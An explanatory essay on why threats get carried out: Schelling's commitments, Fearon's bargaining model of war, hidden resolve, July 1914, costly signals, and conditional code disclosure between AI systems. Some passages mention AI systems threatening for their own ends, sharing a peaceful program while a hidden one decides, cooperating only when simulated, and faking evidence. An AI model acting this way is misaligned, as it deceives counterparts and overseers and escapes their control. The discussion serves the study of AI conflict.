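# How threats come to be carried out when neither side wants it: hidden resolve, misread signals and clashing commitments

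## What a threat is, and when carrying it out is a failure for both sides

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party, at some loss to oneself, unless that party meets a demand. Unions threaten strikes, creditors threaten lawsuits and governments threaten war. People who make such threats usually hope never to carry them out, because they want the demand met and carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. Yet strikes, lawsuits and wars still happen, often between parties who could have settled on terms both would have preferred. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken it up more recently, since AI systems may come to bargain and make threats on behalf of people or for their own ends.

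### A deposit and a lawsuit

A tenant moves out and her landlord keeps the $300 deposit. She writes to demand it back and says she will sue if he doesn't return it. Suppose she would certainly win in court, and a suit would cost each of them $500 in fees and lost time. Suing would leave her $200 worse off than dropping the matter, and it would cost him the deposit plus $500. If she sues anyway, her threat becomes an executed threat, which is one whose harm someone inflicts, as opposed to one that succeeds or that its maker drops.

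Resolve is how much a party is willing to lose rather than give way. A tenant who would pay $250 for the satisfaction of beating a cheat will sue, while one who would pay only $50 will not, though both may send the same letter. Credibility is how strongly others believe that a party will carry out a threat or keep a promise. The landlord has reason to doubt the tenant's threat, because once he has refused, suing would leave any tenant of ordinary resolve worse off.

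She can change that with a commitment, a step that prevents or penalizes any later departure from her stated course. She might sign a contract to give a charity $250 if he refuses to pay and she doesn't sue. Backing down would then cost her $250 and suing only $200, so she will sue. If he pays, the contract costs her nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that the third party to such an arrangement may agree to release her, so the contract binds her only if the charity is hard to reach or doesn't want to renegotiate.

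Commitment and credibility don't always go together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment by what binds the actor and its credibility by what other actors believe. If the landlord never opens the letter in which she tells him about the contract, the contract still binds her but doesn't persuade him.

Some threats need no commitment. If the deposit had been $3,000, the tenant would have gained by suing, and in her letter she would only have been telling the landlord what she was going to do anyway. Schelling is more interested in the threat of an act that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, before or after the event, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour or ramming a car that does not give way.

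### The game of Chicken

The ramming case has a standard model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In this model, called Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must swerve or keep going. The numbers below are one possible set of payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
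| **A goes straight** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Going straight amounts to a threat to crash unless the other driver yields. A does best to go straight if B swerves (10 beats 0) and to swerve if B goes straight (−10 beats −100). So the game has two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver yields, and each driver prefers the one in which the other yields. The crash is the only outcome in the table that both drivers would agree to swap for another.

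The drivers can still crash without either of them being foolish. With these payoffs, going straight is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than 90 percent likely to swerve. Suppose each driver puts the chance at 95 percent. Going straight then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, against −0.5 for swerving, so both go straight and each loses 100.

Instead of guessing whether the other driver will yield, a driver might speed up until he can no longer stop. Schelling explains why this can work using the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident. If one driver has visibly given up control, only the other can still prevent a crash, so he must yield. This works only if the other driver notices in time and hasn't also given up control.

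### Why would anyone carry out a threat?

In Schelling's account, a threat is meant to achieve its maker's goal without being carried out, since carrying it out gains nothing. The more certain it is that the maker would carry it out, the less likely they are to have to. Once the target has refused, the threat has failed in its purpose, and only the commitment gives the maker a reason to go through with it. Both sides then have an interest in undoing that commitment. But Schelling thinks they may be unable to cooperate even on this, because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes, and a maker who has staked their reputation on the threat must first detach that reputation from it.

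War poses the same puzzle on a larger scale. The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why wars recur even though they are costly. He sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who leave the costs to their soldiers and citizens. He then asks how two rational sides that count the costs could fail to find a settlement they both prefer.

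In his example, two people, A and B, have $100 to divide, and they keep whatever split they agree on. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. If they care only about average winnings, each will turn down any offer below $30 and prefer any offer above it to a fight. Both therefore do better than fighting under any split that gives A more than $30 and less than $70, and these splits form the bargaining range.

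In general, let *p* be A's chance of winning and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs, all as fractions of the prize. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers any share *x* above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> than fight. The range between these limits is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> wide, which is the combined cost of the fight. This width doesn't depend on *p*, so a change in the two sides' relative strength moves the range without eliminating it. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning in the $100 example, the range moves to between $60 and $100 but is still $40 wide.

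In the same example, A now demands $60 and threatens to fight if B refuses. B would do better to accept, since the remaining $40 is more than the $30 that a fight is worth. But if B refuses and offers $50, A would also do better to take the $50 than to carry out the threat.

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers especially strong. The first is that there is a true probability that each side would win. If both sides are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. But they cannot both be right, so a range still exists even though neither can see it. The second is that neither side likes to gamble with the whole stake, which Fearon finds plausible for nearly all state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. The third is that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Even when the object seems indivisible,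 as a throne does, they can usually divide it in effect through side payments, links to other issues, or a lottery. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid a war. Nobody seems to have proposed that two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, but where rulers could not make such arrangements, Fearon suspects that domestic politics was a bigger obstacle than the nature of the object.

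### Judging before the fight and after it

Historians often distinguish "unwanted" wars from "wanted" ones, which leaders entered as a costly but worthwhile gamble. Fearon objects that this distinction confuses efficiency judged before a war with efficiency judged after it.

A fight is inefficient *ex post*, or in hindsight, if some other available outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Say A wins the fight over the $100, ending with $80, while B loses $20. If A had received the $100 without a fight, each would be $20 better off. Any fight that costs both sides something is inefficient in this sense, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake. A need not regret the gamble, though, since $80 is more than A could have expected from any reasonable split.

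Under the *ex ante* standard, each side compares a guaranteed split with the $30 it can expect from fighting, before anyone knows who will win. The bargaining range contains the splits that both sides prefer to fighting, and it exists because fighting is wasteful *ex post*. So a leader's belief that a war was worth fighting explains little, because the same leader should have preferred some settlement to the war.

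To say that neither side wanted a threat to end in harm means that both would have preferred a settlement that was available to them. Neither side need have made a mistake. Each of the drivers who went straight at 95 percent, for example, made the best choice available to him given what he believed.

### Four causes of costly conflict

In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni tried to list every possible reason rational parties might fail to reach the range. The list appears in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of their essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The series examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would avoid wasteful fights just because it is intelligent. They count a conflict as costly if it is inefficient *ex post*, and agents as rational if they choose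 whatever has the best expected result by their own beliefs and values. They believe the list is complete except for a few implausible cases, but they offer only an informal argument for this.

The first explanation is private information, meaning facts about a party's own strength or resolve that the other side cannot observe. Country A may think Country B is likely enough to give up early that attacking is worth the risk of a real war. If each had known how willing the other was to fight, they could have settled. So this explanation also needs a reason why the facts stay hidden, for example that a country would expose a weak point in its forces by showing them.

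Commitment inability means that the parties can see a good deal but cannot bind themselves to keep it. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners would both gain from a binding promise to stay silent, but without one, each does better by talking, whatever the other does. A lottery over an indivisible holy site fails in the same way if nothing makes the loser honour the draw. Writers on international relations call these "commitment problems". Clifton and colleagues chose the name "commitment inability" to distinguish them from cases where firm commitments clash.

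Clashing commitments are a form of miscoordination. Both sides know the payoffs, and several settlements are acceptable to both, but they aim for different ones and reach none. Examples include the crash in Chicken and Schelling's two bargainers, who each mail a binding final offer before receiving the other's. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton distinguish this from a failure in which two people want exactly the same thing, such as to meet somewhere in New York, but go to different places. In Chicken, the best outcome for one driver is a poor one for the other, so each has a motive to hold out.

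Finally, some agents may have a taste for conflict. The extreme cases are pure spite, where an agent tries to minimise what another values, and unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish forever than accept anything short of its preferred settlement. Clifton and colleagues think both extremes are unlikely and worry more about milder versions, which narrow the bargaining range and so make every other cause more dangerous. In the $100 example, suppose each side counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents to itself. Fighting is then worth 30 − 15 = $15 to each, and A will insist on at least $43.33, the share at which a settlement is also worth $15. B does the same. The range shrinks from $40 to about $13, although neither side's strength or costs have changed. If each side counts the other's dollar as a loss of a full dollar, the range closes completely.

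Fearon's own list includes private information, commitment problems and, with less conviction, indivisible issues. He leaves out miscoordination because he assumes that parties will reach a mutually good solution if one is available. Clifton and colleagues drop this assumption. That seems right for threats, where there is rarely any doubt that some peaceful outcome exists and the dispute is over which one.

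### Conflict in equilibrium and out of it

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each party's strategy is the best reply to the others'. Clifton and colleagues use it to sort the ways rational agents can fail. Some conflicts can happen even if everyone knows the others' strategies, is uncertain only about their private information, and replies as well as possible. Others can happen only if someone is wrong about another party's strategy.

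Conflict can occur in equilibrium when the parties have private information or cannot commit. A country that attacks after weighing the odds correctly has not misjudged its rival's strategy, and may have met one of the tougher rivals it knew to be possible. Two prisoners who both talk because neither can commit to silence have predicted each other correctly. The full taxonomy includes two rarer cases of conflict in equilibrium. One is an indivisible prize that the parties cannot allot by lottery. The other is a poor equilibrium that the parties settle into although a better one exists, as when two hunters who could bring down a stag together each go after a hare because each expects the other to. Chicken also has an equilibrium of this sort. If both drivers go straight at random one time in ten, neither can gain by changing, and they crash on average once in every hundred games.

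Miscoordination is the main case outside equilibrium. Each of the two drivers was confident that the other would swerve, and each was mistaken; had either known the other's plan, he would have turned the wheel. (Clifton and colleagues mention one more possibility, an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears that the other side punishes cooperators, and they consider it implausible.)

This sorting shows which failures better tools could remove. Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that if agents have no private information, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can both act on the same coin toss, some equilibrium gives them an efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the result to agents who do have private information, if they can disclose it on the condition that the other side also discloses and cooperates. With such tools a peaceful equilibrium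 always exists, but no theorem guarantees that the agents will pick the same one. Two agents with perfect powers of commitment can still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

### Which causes leave both sides with what neither wanted

Private information and miscoordination fit this description well. In both cases, the side making the threat expected the target to yield, or thought it likely enough, and the target expected the threatening side to back down. If both had known the facts, they would have settled.

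Carrying out a threat from pure spite is not a failure for both sides, because the spiteful agent gets what it wanted and there may be no outcome that both parties prefer. Milder spite leaves a narrow range of outcomes that both prefer, which they can still fail to reach for other reasons.

Preventive war is harder to classify because it is wasteful for both sides. Take the $100 example again, and suppose A's chance of winning falls from 50 percent now to 20 percent next year, with only next year's division counting in the end. A fight today is worth $30 to each side. A fight next year will be worth nothing to A and $60 to B, so a settlement at the midpoint of the range both would then accept would give A only $20. B could promise A $35 next year, which would be better for both than fighting now. But A knows that B will then be strong enough to reopen the deal, so A attacks now. Fearon therefore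 treats preventive war as a commitment problem, and does not think that a shift in power alone could make war rational. Hammond and colleagues cite the hypothesis that German fear of a rising Russia, which could not credibly promise to limit its influence, was a major contributor to the First World War.

B did not want this war, but A preferred it to every settlement that would have lasted, and nothing B could say today would have changed A's mind. No threat failed, because there was no demand that B could meet.

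An ordinary threat can also fail because one side can't commit to keeping its word, so the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. For example, a ransomware gang might lock a company's files and demand payment. If the company doubts that the gang would restore them, it may refuse to pay, and the files stay locked even though both sides would have preferred the trade.

### Why research on extreme suffering takes up threats

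An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, divides such risks into natural ones, side effects of the pursuit of other goals, and deliberate harm. Executed threats count as deliberate harm, even though those who carry them out may not want the suffering for its own sake. AI systems that fail to reach a compromise might create suffering as a tactic, and all of them would be worse off afterwards. Most goals an AI might have would give it no reason to cause suffering except where doing so happened to be useful. But someone making a threat looks for whatever the target most wants to prevent, and for a target that cares about the welfare of others, that may be suffering itself. Surrogate goals, a proposed safeguard, would give an AI an extra, harmless goal for others to threaten. Schelling also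 observes that no threat is too large if it works, since nobody then has to carry it out; size becomes a drawback only once it makes the threat hard to believe.

Advanced AI could make threats more harmful and strengthen commitments to carry them out. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, regards the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor, because a fixed population puts some limit on how much misery there can be. He thinks ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats are plausibly risk factors too. Hammond and colleagues expect that AI agents could be used to carry out threats when complicated conditions are met. Such a threat may be believable only to the extent that no human can stop it, which gives the threatener a reason to hand control to the AI. The Soviet Union applied the same reasoning during the Cold War when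 it built the Perimeter system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leadership was incapacitated.

It is very uncertain how likely any of this is. DiGiovanni acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of s-risks and that most agents have better uses for their resources than making others suffer. He also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all. Clifton and colleagues simply assume, in the introduction to their essays for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned with s-risks), that the expected losses from catastrophic AI conflict are large enough to deserve attention. A greater ability to make binding commitments could also help agents avoid conflict, since an agent that can bind itself to a threat can probably bind itself to a peace agreement too.

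## Not knowing how far the other side will go

A threatener has to decide how much to demand, usually without knowing how much the target would bear rather than give in. A larger demand is worth more if accepted, but the target is more likely to refuse it. Powell (2006) describes this as a risk-return trade-off in *War as a Commitment Problem* and notes that the best choice usually leaves some chance of war. So a threatener can weigh the odds correctly and still end up in a fight.

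### Choosing a demand

Fearon modelled the trade-off as a game with two moves. Country A demands a share of a prize, such as a disputed territory, and Country B either accepts or fights. A cannot lower its demand if B refuses.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, A would win a fight with probability 0.5, and fighting would cost A 0.1. Both sides know all this. B's cost of fighting is private information. A knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Costs are measured relative to the value of the territory, so B's cost is low if fighting would do it little harm or if it cares a great deal about the territory. In both cases, a low cost means high resolve.

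If A demands a share *x* and B accepts, B keeps 1 − *x*. If B fights, it can expect 0.5 minus its cost. B therefore fights whenever its cost is below *x* − 0.5. A demand of 0.5 is safe, because even a B with no costs would accept it. Every 0.01 that A adds to that demand raises the chance of a fight by 2.5 percentage points. A's expected payoff is *x* times the chance that B accepts, plus 0.4 (the value of a fight to A) times the chance that B fights.

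| A's demand | Chance of a fight | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A's best demand is 0.65. Asking for another 0.01 would gain A that amount in the 62.5 percent of cases in which B accepts, an average gain of 0.00625. But it would also raise A's chance of ending up with 0.4 instead of 0.65 by 2.5 percentage points, an average loss of 0.00625.

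Now suppose B's cost is 0.1. B fights, because a fight is worth 0.4 to it and accepting would leave it with 0.35. The fight is worth 0.4 to A too. An even split would have given each of them 0.5, and B would have accepted it. But A could not tell this B from one with a cost of 0.3, which would have given up 0.65 without a fight. Averaged over all of B's possible costs, A gains 0.056 by making its demand instead of settling for an even split, while B loses 0.122, and the difference is lost in the fights.

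The same steps give a general formula. Let *p* be A's chance of winning, *c* its cost and *C* the highest cost that B might have. If A demands *p* + *y*, B fights with probability *y*/*C*, and A can expect *p* + *y* − (*y*/*C*)(*y* + *c*). This is largest when *y* = (*C* − *c*)/2, so the chance of a fight is

(*C* − *c*) / (2*C*).

The formula holds if *C* is larger than *c* and the demand doesn't exceed the whole prize. If *c* is at least as large as *C*, A makes the safe demand. Fearon proved more generally that, under a broad range of assumptions about how likely each of B's costs is, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough.

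A's chance of winning doesn't appear in the formula, so two countries that agree about their relative strength can still go to war. Making war more destructive doesn't necessarily make it rarer. If *c* and *C* both double, to 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of a fight is still 37.5 percent, because A is unsure about a wider range of costs. The chance falls if B's lowest possible cost rises and the width of the range stays the same. For instance, if *c* is 0.1 and B's cost is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, A's best demand leads to a fight 25 percent of the time.

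### Why A can't just ask

Fearon wonders why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. The equivalent in the model is for B to announce its cost before A makes a demand. If A believed the announcement, it would demand 0.5 if B claimed to have no costs and 0.9 if B admitted to a cost of 0.4. With a cost of 0.4, B would therefore claim to have none, and keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.1. B would make the same claim whatever its cost, so A learns nothing from it and goes back to demanding 0.65.

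Economists call statements that don't in themselves make the speaker worse off "cheap talk". Fearon proved that cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war in any equilibrium where A doesn't choose its demand at random. He suspects the same is true when A does randomise, but could not prove it.

Talk can sometimes be informative. In some other kinds of bargaining, a costless statement can show that a party is willing to negotiate seriously. Two sides that expect many similar disputes may also protect a reputation for meaning what they say. An announcement can also carry information if it is costly to make, as when a country mobilises its troops.

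A government may be tempted to exaggerate, but it may also be tempted to hide its strength so that it can strike first, or to hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

### Would a different way of bargaining help?

Real negotiators make counter-offers, stall and call in mediators, and a result about one bargaining procedure may not hold for another. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar found that a small change in the timing of offers can remove the trade-off between risk and return. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) avoid this problem by proving results that hold for every procedure in which each side is always free to fight instead of accepting the terms. They use a theorem called the revelation principle, which shows that any equilibrium of any procedure has the same outcome as a much simpler procedure in which each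 side reports its private information and has no reason to lie.

When the costs of fighting are the only private information, some procedures do guarantee peace. An arbitrator could propose that each side take a share equal to its chance of winning, which in the example means an even split. Both sides would accept, whatever their costs. But Fey and Ramsay show that if either side's cost could be as low as zero, any procedure that always ends in peace must give each side an average share equal to its chance of winning, however resolved it is. If a resolved B got more, an irresolute B would imitate it, since doing so would carry no risk of war. So a country can benefit from its resolve only under a procedure that sometimes leads to war.

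That makes it harder to get a peaceful procedure adopted. In the example, A can expect 0.556 from its ultimatum and 0.5 from the arbitrator, so if A can make the ultimatum, it has no selfish reason to agree to arbitration.

### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the model, war can begin without such disagreement, but disagreement can also cause it. In the $100 example, two sides that are both certain of winning can't find a split that satisfies them both. Less confident sides also can't find one if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent and the excess is greater than the combined cost of fighting, as a share of the prize.

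It is less clear how rational leaders could disagree like this. The economist John Harsanyi argued that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should agree on how likely it is. Leaders might fall short of this ideal because they believe their own propaganda about their troops' courage or because the likely course of a war is too complicated to work out. Fearon accepts that both happen but doesn't count either as a fully rational explanation. The remaining explanation is that leaders have private information, such as knowledge of secret plans or new weapons.

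Even this is not enough, because each side knows that the other has secrets too. A general who is 75 percent sure of winning, and who learns that the enemy is just as confident, ought to wonder what the enemy knows. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational parties start from the same beliefs, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

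Real leaders don't seem to reason this way. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that their own side was less likely to win, although leaders very often revised their view of the opponent's resolve. He concluded that limited reasoning may be a more important source of disagreement about strength than military secrets are.

But secrets about strength are a harder problem than secrets about cost. Suppose each country's army is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong army beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and evenly matched armies have even chances. A country with a strong army can then expect to win 65 percent of the time. As before, terms that always keep the peace must give a country the same average share whether its army is strong or weak, since otherwise the weak would pose as strong. Each country must therefore get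 at least what a strong one would expect from war, which is 0.65 minus its cost of fighting. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so if the combined costs are below 0.3, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay prove the general result, and add that a third country could make up the shortfall by paying the two sides to settle.

### July 1914

Fearon uses the crisis of July 1914 to show how hard it is to correct a mistaken view of an opponent's resolve. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia, but German leaders gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier, Secretary of State Jagow had written to the German ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".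 German leaders expected to hear such warnings whether or not Russia meant to fight, so they learned very little from them.

On 26 July the German ambassador in London began reporting that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that France and Britain thought Germany was bluffing about war and would bluff in return by promising to support Russia.

Bethmann was also hiding the extent of German support for Austria. If it came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he might lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and of public opinion in Britain. He therefore avoided asking directly what Britain would do, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. The British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then it was harder for Austria and Germany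 to back down.

Historians disagree about whether this was a miscalculation. Fritz Fischer and his followers argue that Germany wanted the war, in which case its uncertainty about British resolve explains much less. Fearon replies that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's move, though he thinks fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin more willing to take the risk. The two explanations are compatible in the model, where a reason to fight now rather than later acts like a lower cost of fighting for A. If A's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance of war under its best demand rises from 37.5 percent to about 44 percent.

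### The war of 1904

Fearon's example of disagreement about strength is the war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Tsar and his advisers didn't want a war in Asia, which would draw resources away from Europe. But they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the negotiations of 1903, because they thought Japan would not dare to attack and would have to settle for less.

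Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders understood how much a decade of reform and training had improved their untested army. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan couldn't use what it knew to persuade the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how it expected to win would have spoiled its plan of attack.

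*Information, Commitment, and the Russo‐Japanese War of 1904–1905* traces the gaps in what each side knew partly to individuals, societies and governments, as well as to deliberate concealment. It also counts a commitment problem among the war's primary causes. Such a problem would help explain why Japan was in a hurry. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 as one of several sudden shifts in power that made war more likely. If Japan expected Russia to be stronger soon, better information about the present would not have removed its reason to attack.

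Powell raises a broader objection. In the standard models, a country that knew exactly what its opponent would accept would always concede that much, however large the concession, because fighting destroys part of the prize. But Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain about Hitler's aims. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell grants that Germany may still have been unsure of British resolve in 1939, since Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, but he finds the German air offensive of 1940 much harder to explain that way. Hidden resolve also seems a better explanation of how long civil wars start than of why they continue. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, by which time both sides must have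 known a good deal about each other.

### Could AI systems prove their resolve?

A government can't let others inspect its thinking, but an AI system's decisions depend on code and data that another system might be able to read. If B could prove how much it would lose by fighting, A would seem to have no need to gamble.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that leads to a still stronger conclusion, that people who can prove what they know will do so. Suppose each seller of a used car can show buyers an honest inspection report. The owner of the best car will show it, because otherwise buyers will offer only the price of an average car. Buyers then know that a seller without a report doesn't have the best car, so they offer less, and the owner of the second-best car shows a report too. This continues down to the worst car, which buyers can identify even if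 its owner shows no report. Economists call this process unravelling.

It depends on sellers gaining from being recognised, and in Fearon's game B gains nothing. If B proves that its cost of fighting is 0.1, A demands 0.6 and B keeps 0.4, exactly what it could have expected from a fight. The proof prevents the fight, but A takes everything that peace saves, so even a tiny cost of disclosure would deter B from disclosing.

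*From Design to Disclosure (2024)* studies games of this kind, in which the informed party wants to keep some information private because the other side would take the whole surplus if it knew everything. Being able to disclose can leave the informed party worse off. In the example, A might treat silence as a sign of weakness and demand 0.9 from any B that offered no proof. B could then do no better than prove its cost, which would leave it with 0.3 on average, compared with 0.378 when proof was impossible. There would be no fights, but B's designer might well prefer a system that nobody could read.

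Proving strength can also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example adapted from work by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. B's army is either strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Suppose A would gain 0.1 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 0.15 from an attack on the wrong one. A won't attack if the chances are even, but it will if it learns where the spot is. Inspectors measuring the army's strength would also find the spot, so a strong B may refuse inspection even though it could prove its strength. If A then thinks a strong army is unlikely, it will demand more than a strong B will accept, and they will go to war.

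### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side make its disclosure conditional on the other's commitments. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before acting. B's device reveals B's information only if A's device will reveal A's, keep to an agreed split and leave the vulnerable spot alone. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and keeps A's payoff as low as possible.

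DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with devices like these, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least as much as it could get while the other was punishing it. This includes every such outcome that is efficient in hindsight, so hidden information no longer rules out a peaceful settlement. Fey and Ramsay's negative result doesn't apply here because the parties can prove what they say and bind themselves in advance, whereas the countries in Fey and Ramsay's model can lie and can always choose to fight.

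A simple program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would punish a friendly program written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart would. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of disclosing and cooperating without checking. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

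### What stands in the way

DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal, and acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough to achieve it. One obstacle is proving that the code a system shares is the code that controls it. A system could share a peaceful program and let a more aggressive one make the decisions. Even inspecting the genuine code might not be enough, because a program that can detect when it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design guards against this by hiding from each program how many layers of simulation it is in, but that helps only if the shared program is the one making the decisions.

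Sharing code can also reveal the secrets that the conditions are meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each system could put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code in full and report only what both devices had agreed to disclose. Both sides would have to trust the box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more.

A neural network's commitments may be implicit in a vast number of parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment (2025)* also warns that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical, and that different implementations may be incompatible. A system might also need enormous computing power to predict what an equally complex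 one would do in every situation that matters.

The developers would need to do this work before their systems were in serious disputes, which may be when it is riskiest. A developer that delays its system to make it readable could fall behind rivals that don't, and a system that opens itself to inspection before the safeguards are reliable takes the risk that B took with its vulnerable spot. More capable systems might solve the technical problems, but they might also get better at faking the evidence, and it isn't obvious which ability would grow faster.

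Disclosure between AI systems and people could go only one way at best, since people have no source code to share. Goldstein, a philosopher, expects the two sides to have unusual trouble agreeing on who would win a conflict, because there would be no earlier wars to judge by and benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory. He recognises that this alone needn't cause disagreement, since both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But he thinks that many people would be overconfident because they see AI systems as obedient tools, and that AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same data. Harsanyi's argument would then offer little reassurance, because the two sides might reach different estimates even if they shared all their information.

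## Showing resolve by raising the danger

A party that can't let others inspect its reasoning can still show its resolve through its actions. An unresolved party can also claim to be resolved, so a convincing signal has to be something that only a resolved party would find worth doing. Economists and political scientists call this a costly signal. The party may spend money, accept a penalty for backing down later, or create a risk of disaster for both sides. The last two can persuade the other side and still raise the chance of conflict, because penalties make retreat harder and shared risks make disaster more likely.

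### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, and can't recover the money whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie their own hands with a step that harms them only if they later back down, such as a public vow. The tenant who promised a charity $250 tied her hands. If she had instead paid a lawyer $250 for a stern letter, the landlord might have concluded that she was serious, but the letter would have given her no more reason to sue.

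Suppose country B demands an island that belongs to country A. Only A knows what the island is worth to it, and B thinks any value from 0 to 100 points is equally likely. A war would do A 30 points of harm and give it an even chance of keeping the island, so A would rather fight than give up the island only if it values it above 60. There is a 20 percent chance that B is resolved enough to fight even if A is certain to fight back. Otherwise, B will drop its demand once it is convinced that A would fight.

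A can convince B that it would fight by visibly spending 48. If A values the island at less than 60, it would back down when B resisted. Its bluff would succeed 80 percent of the time, so it would gain less than 48 on average, which wouldn't cover the spending. The expense is worthwhile only if A would fight. Slantchev's *Military Threats* explains that leaders in Fearon's model use only one level of spending because a smaller sum would leave B in doubt and a larger one would be a waste.

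A can instead make a public vow that its leader would lose 30 by breaking. Even an A that cared nothing for the island would lose only 30 by fighting, so any leader who makes this vow will keep it. A loses nothing by the vow if B gives way, so it is worth making for any A that values the island above about 7.

| | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| **A signals if it values the island above** | 60 | about 7 |
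| **Chance of war** | 8% | 19% |
| **A's average gain over giving up the island** | 7 | 39 |

Fearon's general results show the same pattern. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely, and they never bluff with either kind of signal.

The additional wars come from countries that would not otherwise have fought. Suppose A values the island at 40, makes the vow, and then learns that B is resolved. Fighting is worth −10 to A, while handing over the island at the start would have been worth 0. But backing down after the vow is worth −30, so A fights, even though B would also have preferred to get the island without a war.

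Real signals often combine the two kinds. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also improves a country's chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive to it. Bluffing becomes possible in his model. In *Military Threats* he argues that such moves can make war less likely than other ways of applying pressure. But they are expensive, and a leader who considers the expense may decide that it is easier to fight.

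### A crisis with mounting costs

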